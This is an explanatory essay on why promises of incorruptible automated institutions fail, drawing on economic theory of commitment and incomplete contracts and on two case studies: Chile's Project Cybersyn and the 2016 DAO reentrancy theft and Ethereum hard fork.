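# Why promises of incorruptible automated institutions keep failing

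## What an incorruptible automated institution is supposed to be

An automated institution is an arrangement in which software, rather than an official, makes or carries out decisions about people's money or rights. Examples include a program that scores bids for a road contract and one that holds a fund's assets and pays them out after a vote. People have proposed such arrangements for about fifty years, often to save time or money, and often in the hope of ending officials' dishonesty.

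Some makers have stated that hope strongly. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a computer program in 2016, advertised the "steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", a phrase the US Securities and Exchange Commission later quoted in its report on the fund. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as the minister who would award the state's contracts. Rama said it would help make Albania a country whose public tenders (competitions in which companies bid for government work) were "100% free of corruption" (The Express Tribune, 2025).

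### Three promises in one word

Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain, as when an official sells one bidder the other bidders' prices. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it requires a person whom others have trusted with power. Two other kinds of abuse fall partly or wholly outside it. Capture means gaining lasting control of an institution and using it for one's own ends, as when a construction company's friends write the bidding rules year after year. An exploit takes value from a system through moves that its rules permit but its designers did not intend. For example, if a scoring formula counts only the first year's price, a company can win by bidding one euro for the first year and ten times the going rate for the second. That company has betrayed nobody's trust, so a tender system could be free of corruption in the strict sense and still lose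 the state a great deal of money.

"Incorruptible" also combines three promises. The first is a decision-maker whom nobody can bribe. Rama promised this of Diella, and *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reported the claim that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The second is a set of rules that nobody can bend, whether to help a relative or to serve a good cause. The third, made in The DAO's slogan, is enforcement that nobody can stop: once the conditions are met, the money moves, even if a manager or a judge objects.

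An institution can keep one of these promises and break the others. A judge with wide discretion can refuse bribes and still bend the rule to fit the case. A customs tariff can be fixed to the cent while the inspector who decides what is in the crate takes bribes. A court can rule honestly and follow the law, and the government can still ignore the judgment.

### The case for binding rules

Economists treat bribery as a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the public, hands a task to an agent, here an official, whose interests differ from its own and whose work it can only partly observe. The obvious remedy is to pay the agent for results, but this draws effort away from work that is hard to measure. UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) gives the example of teachers, who will put less effort into creativity if their school rewards them for test scores.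 Replacing the official with software, which has no private interests, solves only half of the problem, because bidders will still tailor their bids to whatever the software measures.

But even a government that has no private interests and wants exactly what its citizens want can do worse if it stays free to choose later than if it binds itself now, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. This was surprising because the problem remains even when everyone has the same tastes. Nobody needs a theory to explain why people complain about greedy despots, as Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

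One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. In a version with invented figures, houses on the plain are worth 30 million more to their owners than the same houses up the hill. Without protection, they would suffer 80 million in flood damage. A levee would prevent the damage and cost taxpayers elsewhere 50 million.

- If nobody builds, the country gains and loses nothing.
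- If people build and the government adds a levee, the result is 30 − 50 = −20.
- If people build and the government refuses a levee, the result is 30 − 80 = −50.

Once the houses are built, a well-meaning government will build the levee, because the country then loses 20 million instead of 50 million. Families know this, so they build, collect their 30 million and leave others to pay for the levee. If the government could not build a levee under any circumstances, families would weigh a gain of 30 million against a loss of 80 million and stay on the hill.

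On the same figures, the rule can also leave the government worse off. If the houses go up regardless with probability *p*, perhaps because the families misread the flood map, the bound government loses 50*p* on average, while the free one loses 20 every time. Binding is better only if *p* is below 0.4, so a government that adopts a rule nobody can bend is relying on such surprises being rare.

Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model unemployment equals *u\** + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*), where *u\** is the natural rate, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive constant. Unemployment drops below its natural rate only when inflation exceeds expectations. A policymaker who is free to act each year is tempted to add a little surprise inflation, people come to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. The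 Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s, which left people in charge, to this research.

Milton Friedman had argued that policymakers should follow rules because they do not know enough about when and how their actions work. A better forecaster would weaken that argument but not Kydland and Prescott's, because their policymaker already knows how the economy responds. A brilliant, unbribable AI that made the best available decision each day would build the levee too. Getting the benefit of commitment requires the second promise, and probably the third, as well as the first.

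### Blockchains, smart contracts and DAOs

A parliament can repeal the limits it sets on itself. Blockchains appeal to people partly because they seem to make such commitments harder to undo.

A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers, which no single party can alter. The computers add entries in batches, called blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match and the other computers reject the altered copy. A token is a unit that the ledger records as belonging to an account, and whoever knows that account's secret key can transfer it. Some tokens work as money, and some give their holder a vote.

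Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, run programs as well as recording payments. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. Two people betting on a football match could each send it 100 dollars' worth of tokens, and it would pay the combined 200 to the winner without a bookmaker. A DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, is a pool of assets governed by smart contracts and the votes of token holders. Someone proposes a payment, and the holders vote, usually in proportion to their tokens. If the proposal passes, the program sends the money without a treasurer's signature. One early DAO was itself named The DAO, with a capital T.

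Even if no single party controls a blockchain, many parties acting together can change it. People write the software that its computers run, and if enough people adopt a new version, the ledger follows it. For this reason, the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi holds that no network is trustless, according to *Lessons Learned from theDAO Project* (Lemmerman, 2016). Users of a blockchain trust its developers, its other users and the operators of its computers to keep it going.

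### What no contract settles in advance

Real agreements meet many more kinds of surprise than the one in the flood-plain example, and economists have a theory of what happens then. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the observation that it may be extremely costly to write down what everyone must do in every situation. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest illustration, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants another run, which the contract doesn't cover, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the printing press.

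In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) says the critical question about an incomplete contract is "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" Suppose a power station sets up beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later the ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine can supply cheap, dirty coal or demand a high price for clean coal. Private prisons' contracts with American governments cover food, hygiene, health care and much else, but Hart and two colleagues argued that they leave large gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. Under such a contract, a company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, which is an exploit in the sense given above even though it involves no software.

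Some economists do not accept that the gaps are unavoidable. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that clever procedures could achieve much of what ownership does. Suppose the mine's manager must state her cost, and she says 100 a tonne. The power station may challenge her and allege 60. She then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer to sell at 80. If her cost is 100, she will refuse, and the power station pays a fine as well. If she accepts, she has shown that she lied, and her fine goes to the power station. Knowing all this, she tells the truth from the start. Hart replied that eighteen years later he knew of nobody who had used such a scheme. He concluded, with some regret, that the parties to real contracts are not fully rational.

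Holden and Malani, in *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts*, make a serious economic argument for unstoppable code. Some solutions to the holdup problem require a very strong commitment to go through with specific trades, which present contracts and courts cannot supply. A smart contract could, because it can hold fines in advance and pay them out automatically. Rodrigues, in *Law and the Blockchain*, argues that smart contracts are as incomplete as any others but sit outside the body of law that fills gaps with default rules.

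Both can be right, since they address different gaps. Holden and Malani's device helps two parties who can foresee their dispute, but it does little for a situation that neither imagined. When a written contract doesn't cover a situation, people notice the gap and argue about it. A program instead does whatever its instructions happen to produce, even in a situation its author never considered. Anyone who can change the program holds the residual rights, and if nobody can, those rights pass in effect to the first person who notices what the program allows.

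### Two meanings of "code is law"

Defenders of unstoppable code often borrow the phrase "code is law" from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, but Lessig was calling for citizens to scrutinise programmers as they scrutinise legislators. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) argues that each age has a regulator that threatens liberty, and that people who equated liberty with freedom from government were failing to see that the new regulator was code. A website that demands a real name, for example, constrains its visitors much as a statute would. A year earlier, *The Code Is the Law* (Lessig, 1999) had argued that since software already regulates, people should ask whether it does so openly and whether it serves values they hold.

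"Code is law" began as a description but became a slogan stating a rule. The Block's *The unbearable memeness of being* (2019) mocks cryptocurrency enthusiasts for taking it to mean that software instructions can literally become law and replace human systems. On this reading, whatever a smart contract permits is legitimate, including an exploit. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *We need to stop confusing code for law*, objects that code determines what a person can do, not what that person has a right to do. Myers, in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, adds that the slogan contradicts itself as soon as people put it into practice. Myers's example is Ethereum Classic, a blockchain whose supporters hold to the strict reading but whose developers hired lawyers when attackers rewrote part of its ledger.

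### Five points of control

If someone always decides what has been left out, there are five places to look for that person, and even a vending machine has all five.

| Point of control | Vending machine | Online tender portal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The owner sets the prices | Officials and consultants decide what a bid must contain and how to weigh price against quality |
| Supplying the inputs | Customers insert coins, or metal discs of the same size and weight | Companies upload bids, and inspectors certify past work |
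| Running the system | An operator stocks the machine and keeps the key | An agency or its contractor runs the servers and may see bids early |
| Amending it | A technician changes the price list | Whoever can install an update changes the scoring |
| Stopping or overriding it | Anyone near the socket pulls the plug | A minister cancels the tender, or a court annuls the award |

The three promises cover only part of this list. An unbribable decision-maker addresses only some of the risk in running the system, since people still look after the servers. Unbendable rules address amendment, and unstoppable enforcement addresses overriding. None of the three addresses who writes the rules or who supplies the inputs. A company that gets its own brand of asphalt written into the specification, or that submits forged certificates, has no need to bribe the scoring software.

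The points also conflict. A program that nobody can amend is safe from tampering but cannot be repaired. An emergency switch protects users from a faulty program but gives whoever holds the switch power over them. Designers can move these powers around, divide them or make them visible to the public, but it is hard to see how they could abolish them. Albania's government did not try to. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* cites a decree of 19 September 2025 under which the prime minister takes responsibility for Diella. So the questions for each case are who held each of the five points, how they came to hold it, and what they did with it.

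### How the cases were chosen

The cases run from a control room in Chile in the early 1970s to AI agents in 2026. Nearly all failed or came under attack, which is why they were chosen. Failures leave good records because investigators, courts and investors examine them closely, whereas a payment system that works without incident for ten years attracts little study.

Because these cases were chosen for their failures, they can show that a route to control exists and that somebody took it, but not how often such institutions fail. They also cannot show that software does worse than the officials it replaced, who have failures of their own. A separate group of cases covers programmes in which automation did reduce corruption. Those cases cannot provide a failure rate either, but they do show which of the five points their designers managed to secure.

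## Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971 to 1973

Project Cybersyn was an attempt to help the Chilean state run its nationalised factories with one computer, a control room and a network of telex machines (typewriters that exchange messages over a line). Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, according to *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015). Most later accounts of the project, including critical ones, depend on the historian Eden Medina's research.

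The state development corporation, CORFO, had to manage these companies with little experience. The government sent in managers called interventors, and the parties in Allende's coalition divided the posts equally, regardless of how much talent each party could supply. Many interventors were able and dedicated, but some were unqualified and others corrupt, as Medina (2006) records in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*. Workers in some factories refused to listen to a manager from a rival party. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post at CORFO, wrote to ask for advice from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant whose books he had studied. Beer arrived that November, for a fee of $500 a day.

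### The Liberty Machine

In a 1971 essay, "The Liberty Machine", Beer described government as an "elaborate and ponderous machine". He proposed replacing its paperwork with operations rooms that would receive figures almost as events happened, so that "competent information is free to act". Officials would deal with problems as soon as they learned of them, guided by expert knowledge instead of bureaucratic politics.

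In a passage of *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) posted online by a reader, rhatto, Medina points out that Beer never examined what makes information competent or what should happen when experts disagree. It is also unclear how he distinguished bureaucracy from checks and balances, which also slow officials down but can prevent abuse.

Beer had an answer to the fear that fast information would let the centre run everything. His field, management cybernetics, applied ideas about how machines and organisms regulate themselves to the running of companies. It borrowed a law from the cybernetician Ross Ashby that a controller needs as much "variety" as the thing it controls. Variety is the number of different states that a system can be in. Suppose an office in Santiago can only tell a cotton mill to speed up or slow down. Neither order is much use against a broken loom, a shortage of dye,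 a power cut or a quarrel between shifts. The people in the mill can respond in far more ways, so the office does better to leave them alone and step in only when they fail.

Beer built this into his viable system model, which divides any organisation into five levels. Individual plants form the lowest level and largely run themselves. Above them, one level passes information between the plants and another directs daily operations as a whole. The top two levels plan for the future and set the overall direction. They intervene in production only if the lower levels cannot fix a serious fault in the time allowed. Beer thought the same pattern held for a factory, an industry and a nation. When he explained it to Allende, the president insisted that the system behave in a "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic manner".

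Neither man wanted a computer that would decide without people. Beer called the operations room a "control machine comprising men and artifacts in symbiotic relationship", and its designers gave it seven chairs because an odd number prevents tied votes. Cybersyn is therefore a borderline case of an automated institution, since its software decided only which faults to report to people. Nobody called it incorruptible, either. The closest anyone came was in "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born", a song Beer requested from the folk singer Ángel Parra, which Medina interprets as hinting that technology might end political corruption.

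### Four parts, unevenly finished

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviews Medina's book in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), ranks the project's four parts by how complete and useful they were: the telex network first, then the statistical software, the economic simulator and the operations room.

Chile had about fifty computers in 1971. The state's computing company owned four mainframes and could spare time on one, so Beer designed a system for every factory to share it. The national telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. The team used them, and sometimes won over reluctant managers by offering free installation. Each firm could send its figures once a day, but the staff had to keep reminding managers to do so. By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7% of the nationalised firms, which together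 brought in half of the sector's revenue.

The software, Cyberstride, checked those figures for signs of trouble. Consultants at Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version, which produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. Other engineers visited the factories, drew flowcharts of production and chose a handful of measures to watch in each. These usually included raw materials, energy and the share of workers absent that day, which the team took as a sign of "social unease".

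The simulator, CHECO, was supposed to let ministers test a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, directed most of the work. The team checked the model against national statistics and got poor results, which they blamed on the statistics being late. CHECO never got past the experimental stage, and Shalizi notes that Medina's book mentions no decision-maker who consulted it.

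Photographs of the operations room, with its white fibreglass chairs and armrest buttons, made it famous. The screens, which looked like computer displays, showed slides from projectors behind the wall, and graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand. When a warning about a factory reached the room, an attendant printed it on a strip of acrylic and fixed it to a panel from behind. Allende tried the room at the end of December 1972, on a day so hot that the electronics failed. One of the designers told Medina that "the projectors went crazy" and that a visitor would press the button for one slide and get another.

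### What the software calculated

Tonnes of cement and metres of cloth are hard to compare, so Beer converted them into ratios. His book *Brain of the Firm*, which the whole team read, distinguishes three levels of achievement. Actuality is what a plant is producing now. Capability is what it could produce now, with the same resources and under the same constraints, if people ran it as well as possible. Potentiality is what it could produce if its owners also developed its resources and removed the constraints, using methods that already exist. Three indices follow:

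- Productivity = actuality ÷ capability
- Latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- Performance = actuality ÷ potentiality, which equals productivity × latency

Suppose a hypothetical mill weaves 600 rolls of cloth a day. It could weave 800 with its present looms and staff, and 1,000 with a better power supply and some new machines. Its productivity is 0.75, its latency is 0.8 and its performance is 0.6. If a yarn shortage then cuts output to 480, productivity drops to 0.6 and performance to 0.48, but latency stays at 0.8. An official can see from these figures that the problem is in the mill's daily operation and that new machines would not fix it.

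The score's weakness is that it depends on an estimate of what the mill could produce. A manager who persuades the visiting engineer that the mill can make only 640 rolls will score 0.94 for the same 600 and look excellent. Shalizi says that managers might have fudged their figures to hide problems, exaggerate their distress or set themselves easy targets, and that this would have mattered if Cybersyn had ever become important. Medina's book does not discuss this risk.

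Cyberstride then had to identify which changes in an index needed attention. The programmers used a forecasting method that P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971, rather than an alarm set at a fixed level, which would go off whenever a delivery came late and could miss a slow decline for weeks. The method tracks several possible explanations of the latest figures and, after each new figure, gives more probability to those that predicted it best. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from Medina's book, lists the possibilities that the Chilean software covered: a linear trend, an exponential trend, a step to a new level, or an anomaly that would soon return to normal.

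Suppose the mill's productivity has hovered around 0.75 for months, then falls to 0.60 one day. The cause could be a brief power cut, which would make the fall a blip, or a wrecked boiler, which would make it a lasting step. The reading fits both equally well, so the odds depend on how often each kind of change has happened before. If blips have been three times as common as steps, the odds are three to one in favour of a blip. The next day's figure is 0.61, which is far more likely if the boiler is still broken than if the power is back on. If it is thirty times as likely, the odds become thirty to three, or ten to one, in favour of a step. A second reading of 0.74 would instead have raised the odds of a blip.

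A trend, by contrast, becomes apparent over several days. In the series 0.75, 0.73, 0.71, 0.69, no single day looks alarming, but each figure is below what a steady level would predict, which makes it slightly more likely that the mill has begun to decline.

The method needs a second reading to tell a blip from a lasting change, which made delays more harmful. On the first mainframe the team used, processing could take more than 48 hours, so they moved to a less busy one. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022), Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, admits that data and reports still ran a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". Shalizi judges that the lag made Cyberstride a complete failure as an early warning system and gave busy managers little reason to send their figures promptly. But the government had previously waited six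 months for economic statistics. From late 1972, CORFO used the telex network to produce a daily report for the president from figures only several days old. This was an improvement, though the figures still came too late to prevent a boiler failure.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners went on strike against the government. They stopped carrying food, fuel and raw materials, and blocked roads so that others couldn't. Business associations joined them and shut out their own workers and customers. Substantial money from the United States government supported the strikers.

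Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace for the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists, and specialised centres for transport, energy, food supply and other needs. Telex machines, many of them already installed for Cybersyn, connected the centres. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. A factory running out of fuel could report it, and the industrial centre would ask which other factory had some to spare. Drivers and managers reported which roads were open. A CORFO official in charge of energy credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government. He also valued the written record, which a telephone call doesn't leave, because it let people go back and correct mistakes.

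According to a 2012 extract from Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, people inside and outside the project later agreed that the network had helped the government survive. The strike ended in early November with a political compromise, in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet and temporarily appeased the conservatives. Popular retellings credit the network with more, and New Socialist lists the defeat of the truckers among Cybersyn's successes. Even with good coordination, 200 trucks could not do the work of 40,000. On Shalizi's reading of Medina's evidence, the network probably gave the government more time and a stronger bargaining position. He adds that the effort seems to have made no use of Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have served as well. Flores said "Forget technology" when he described the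 command centres, because he cared most about having the right people in one place. Medina thinks this too simple, since those people relied on the machines to reach the rest of the country.

The strike increased the team's influence. Allende made Flores minister of the economy, and Flores believed the network was part of the reason. Herman Schwember, a member of the team, wrote to Beer that "our actual influence and power has exceeded our best imagination". But in his new post, Flores came to think that even a finished Cybersyn could do nothing about Chile's worst problems, which included runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding and the threat of violence. Beer's ambitions meanwhile grew to include distribution, consumption and the reform of government, and by February 1973 he felt that his friendship with Flores had almost completely collapsed.

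### How the factories lost their head start

Cybersyn was supposed to protect each factory's autonomy by delaying warnings to higher levels of management. When Cyberstride detected something abnormal, only the factory's interventor would be told at first, and he would have a set time to fix it in his own way. If he failed, the warning would go to the committee for his industry, then to CORFO's management and finally to the operations room. Engineers set the length of the delay for each firm. Beer called this work "designing freedom", because a longer delay gave the factory more independence from state control.

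In practice the delay disappeared. Medina reports in her book (pp. 183–184, quoted by Shalizi) that the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room at CORFO and Espejo, in CORFO's informatics directorate, "all at the same time". She suggests that one of the main protections of the factories' autonomy may have disappeared simply because a member of the telex staff walked down the corridor to pass on the news. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, described to Medina an even more centralised routine, in which his office ran the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors at all. The two accounts disagree about whether the factory was told, but in both CORFO was told immediately.

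This could have happened without anyone wishing to take power from the factories. The only computer was in Santiago, so every warning reached government staff before the factory's managers could know about it. To keep the promise, those staff had to withhold news of a breakdown from their own superiors, who had strong reasons to want it during severe shortages. Staff had been instructed to observe the delay, but nothing in the machinery enforced it. In terms of the five points of control, the people who ran the system had in effect amended it. A different layout could have made the delay much harder to remove. Shalizi observes that today each manager could run the fault-finding software on a phone, in which case the centre would learn of a fault only when the manager chose to report it.

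The safeguard's design also had a limit. The critic Werner Ulrich pointed out in 1981 that the system, not the factory, determined what counted as an emergency and when the government should step in. Beer had wanted workers to help set the levels that triggered an alert, but Medina found that engineers and operations researchers set almost all of them.

### Dashboard or instrument of control

British and Chilean journalists discovered Cybersyn in early 1973, and many were alarmed. The *Observer* announced "Chile Run by Computer" in January. In February, the Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* wrote that the governing coalition "controls us by computer", and an editorial in *New Scientist* warned that if Cybersyn succeeded, Beer would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history". Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, wrote to *New Scientist* that he did not believe a small team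 could have built such a system in a few months with primitive equipment, and that he was glad the system was only a bad dream.

Grosch was nearer the truth than the *Observer*. One shared mainframe that received a dozen figures a day from a minority of the nationalised factories could not run an economy or spy on a population. Medina argues that these limits protected people because the state could not see most of what went on in a factory. That protection came from a shortage of equipment, and she warns that it has vanished now that data are cheap to collect.

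In April 1973 Beer himself warned that if others took the tools without the rest of the design, the tools "could become instruments of oppression". He had reason to worry, since the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems.

Shalizi thinks that a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering example of what managers now call a dashboard, a display that tracks indicators and flags sudden changes. Dashboards can be useful, but he dismisses the idea that Cybersyn was a decentralised planning system as nonsense. The software did not allocate anything, so if it flagged a shortage of some material, managers and officials had to scramble to find another supplier themselves. One central machine did all the computing, and ordinary workers had almost no part in the system.

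Medina is more sympathetic to Cybersyn, which she sees as an unusual case of engineers trying to build political values into a machine, and of a state asking them for something other than profit. Yet much of the evidence against the grander claims comes from her research. Beer wanted workers to model their own factories, but in many plants the engineers condescended to them or dealt only with the management, and most workers never heard of the system. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, wrote to Beer in 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. People accepted the work, he said, as long as it gave them tools for "a more effective traditional management". At one maker of electrical appliances, the interventor found that employees liked the indices and used them as a basis for bonuses, but the factory dropped the project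 when he left. On this evidence, Shalizi's dashboard is a good description of what people used in 1972 and 1973. Medina's account, which does not claim that the designers succeeded, is the better guide to what they were attempting.

Looking back after fifty years, Espejo accepts that some criticism of the technology was fair but says it overlooks what he considers the project's great contribution, Beer's model of organisation. Most of the project's resources, however, went into the real-time tools, and Espejo is not a neutral judge, since he has spent much of his career developing and teaching the model. He gives the example of Uruguay, where a later government adopted the forecasting software for the president's office but, by his account, left out the analysis of organisation that was meant to balance power between the government and companies. He writes that systems that inform executives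 are still easier to introduce, and that the society Cybersyn pointed towards remains a utopia.

In August 1973 the truck owners struck again. The telex network once more helped the government find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles that kept running, and by the middle of the month twenty people had died. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace. One member of the military attacked the slides from the operations room with a knife. Others questioned the engineers about how the system worked, but soon lost interest. The new regime later privatised most of the firms that Cybersyn was supposed to help manage. Cyberstride had produced its first printout less than eighteen months before the coup, and the country had spent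 much of that time in crisis, so nobody knows how the system would have performed in the long run.

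## The DAO of 2016 and the reversal of its code

Cybersyn's factories lost their head start because only an instruction to staff protected it. The makers of The DAO wanted rules that no member of staff could set aside. Their investment fund opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 30 April 2016, and for four weeks anyone could buy its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency. A later investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2017) put the sale at about 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. According to DuPont's *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, this was around 14% of all the ether in existence and a record for crowdfunding.

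Companies that wanted money would submit proposals for the token holders to vote on. Slock.it, a small company, had written the fund's rules in about 900 lines of code. Its founder Christoph Jentzsch told DuPont that he thought of the fund as a very large joint bank account.

### The people inside the machine

A proposal could reach the token holders only if the fund's curators let it through. The curators were partly a safeguard, there to check that a proposal was what it appeared to be before the program sent it millions of dollars. The SEC's report found that Slock.it had chosen the curators and that the curators had "considerable power" over what went to a vote. DuPont says that DAOhub, an online community that Slock.it encouraged, appointed them. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* names eleven curators, including Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin. Two of the eleven also appear on its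 list of people connected with Slock.it, though one resigned as a curator before the theft.

Slock.it also hoped to be the fund's first big contractor. The most popular idea among investors was the company's plan for "smart" locks, which would let people rent out their homes and pay the token holders a fee for each use. Some investors were uneasy that the company had built the fund largely to be paid by it.

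The voting rules also discouraged opposition. BitMEX explains that a holder who voted against a project that passed still became an investor in it, while a holder who abstained did not. Sceptics therefore had reason to abstain, so the count would exaggerate support. Three researchers, Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir (one of the fund's curators) and Emin Gün Sirer, published an analysis of such flaws in late May. The blog post announcing it, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016), asked for a pause before the fund spent anything.

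### An exit built to protect minorities

In any fund that obeys a majority vote, the majority can vote to pay itself everything. (Attackers have since robbed other DAOs this way, with votes they had bought or borrowed.) The DAO's designers therefore let any member who disliked a decision "split" from the fund, and the attacker used this feature. A member split by creating a child DAO, a copy with the same code, and moving a share of the ether into it.

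In simplified form, the program handled a departure in three steps:

1. Look up how much the member owns.
2. Send that amount.
3. Reduce the member's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can itself be a program, and when ether arrives that program runs before the sender's program goes on to its next step. DAO Wiki's *Potential attacks* describes what follows if the recipient uses this moment to ask for the money again. The fund has not reached step 3, so it looks up the old balance and pays a second time. Suppose a fund holds 100 ether, of which one member owns 10:

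| Request | Balance on record | Payment | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Second, made during the first payment | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Third, made during the second payment | 10 | 10 | 70 |

When the member's program stops making requests, the fund carries out step 3 once for each request, setting the balance to zero each time. By then the member has taken 30 ether on a balance of 10. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented this, because the balance would already have been zero at the second request.

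Programmers knew about this kind of bug before the theft. Another project, MakerDAO, had tested the attack on its own code, found that it worked and alerted The DAO's developers. The R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance* quotes Stephan Tual, Slock.it's chief operating officer, announcing on 12 June that no funds were at risk. DuPont calls the statement technically true because built-in delays stopped anyone from leaving quickly with the money, but Tual later regretted it. Slock.it and others had searched the code for the bug and missed it.

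Slock.it was preparing a corrected version, but token holders had to approve the change first, after a proposed two-week review. The theft began on 17 June, five days after Tual's statement. An ordinary company would have shut down its payment system while it looked for the fault. No one at The DAO had the authority to do that, and this had been one of its selling points.

### Freezing the thief or rewriting the ledger

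A Reddit user gave the first public warning, writing that the fund seemed to be "getting drained right now". DuPont reports that within hours a member of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind Ethereum's development, had gathered the main developers in a private chat. They pressed the large exchanges to halt trading in ether, and after some resistance the exchanges agreed. The attacker stopped after taking about 3.6 million ether, roughly 30% of the fund.

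That ether was now in a child DAO, which had its own waiting period. Buterin told users the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (Buterin, 2016), that the attacker could not withdraw any of it for about 27 days. Turning a child's holdings back into ether took another 34 days, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). Slock.it's program enforced these delays on the thief as strictly as on everyone else, and without them the ether would have been gone before users could debate what to do about it.

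On 21 June a group of developers calling themselves the Robin Hood Group used the same bug to take the rest of the fund, about 8.1 million ether, before anyone else could. They could have attacked the thief's child DAO too, since it ran the same code, but the thief could have done the same to them. BitMEX describes the likely result as an endless series of splits in which neither side ever got the money out.

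Hacking Distributed (2016) estimated that The DAO's investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money if Ethereum's users did nothing more. The developers first planned to block the thief. Miners, whose computers added blocks to Ethereum's ledger in return for fees and new ether, would install software that refused any transaction taking money out of The DAO or its children. Developers call such a change a soft fork because it only tightens the existing rules.

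In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) explained how miners would decide on the freeze. Each block already had a limit on how much computation it could contain, which miners could raise or lower slightly. If the limit had fallen to 4 million units or less by block 1,800,000, due around 30 June, the freeze would take effect. Miners who did nothing were counted as voting against it. People who owned ether but did not mine had no vote, and Szilágyi wrote that the update had "little relevance" to them.

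The developers abandoned the freeze before it took effect because it would have made the network easy to clog. Ethereum normally charges for computation even when a transaction fails, which makes such an attack expensive. Under the freeze, miners would often have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, they would have had to discard it and forgo the fee. Anyone could therefore have sent miners long calculations that ended with a call to The DAO, without paying for them. Hacking Distributed published the problem on 28 June, and the Foundation issued its own warning, *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016), the same day.

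That left a hard fork, a change that breaks the existing rules, so that computers running the old and new software no longer agree on the ledger. Fortune (2016) called it the "nuclear option". Under the specification in Wilcke (2016), *To fork or not to fork*, the record of the theft would stay in place, although many accounts say the fork rolled back or erased the theft. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its children, without any owner's signature, to a contract whose main function was to give token holders 1 ether for every 100 tokens they handed in.

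The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported that day in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 12 million ether had moved and roughly 85% of miners were working on the new version. Others kept running the old version, where the theft had not been reversed. Within three days, a large exchange was trading the old chain's currency as Ethereum Classic, at up to a third of the price of ether on the new chain.

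### Whether the attacker broke any rule

The day after the attack, someone claiming to be the attacker published an open letter, though nobody has proved who wrote it. The writer said they had examined the code, found a "feature" that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether" (Fortune, 2016). The claim had some basis in The DAO's published terms, which said that its code took precedence over any description of it. The blog Hacking Distributed, whose writers had no liking for the attacker, doubted that the word "hack" even applied. A bug is a departure from what a program is supposed to do, and The DAO had no statement of that apart from the code itself. The blog argued that if the attacker had lost money by misreading the code, the developers would have kept it and told him that this was how the new world worked.

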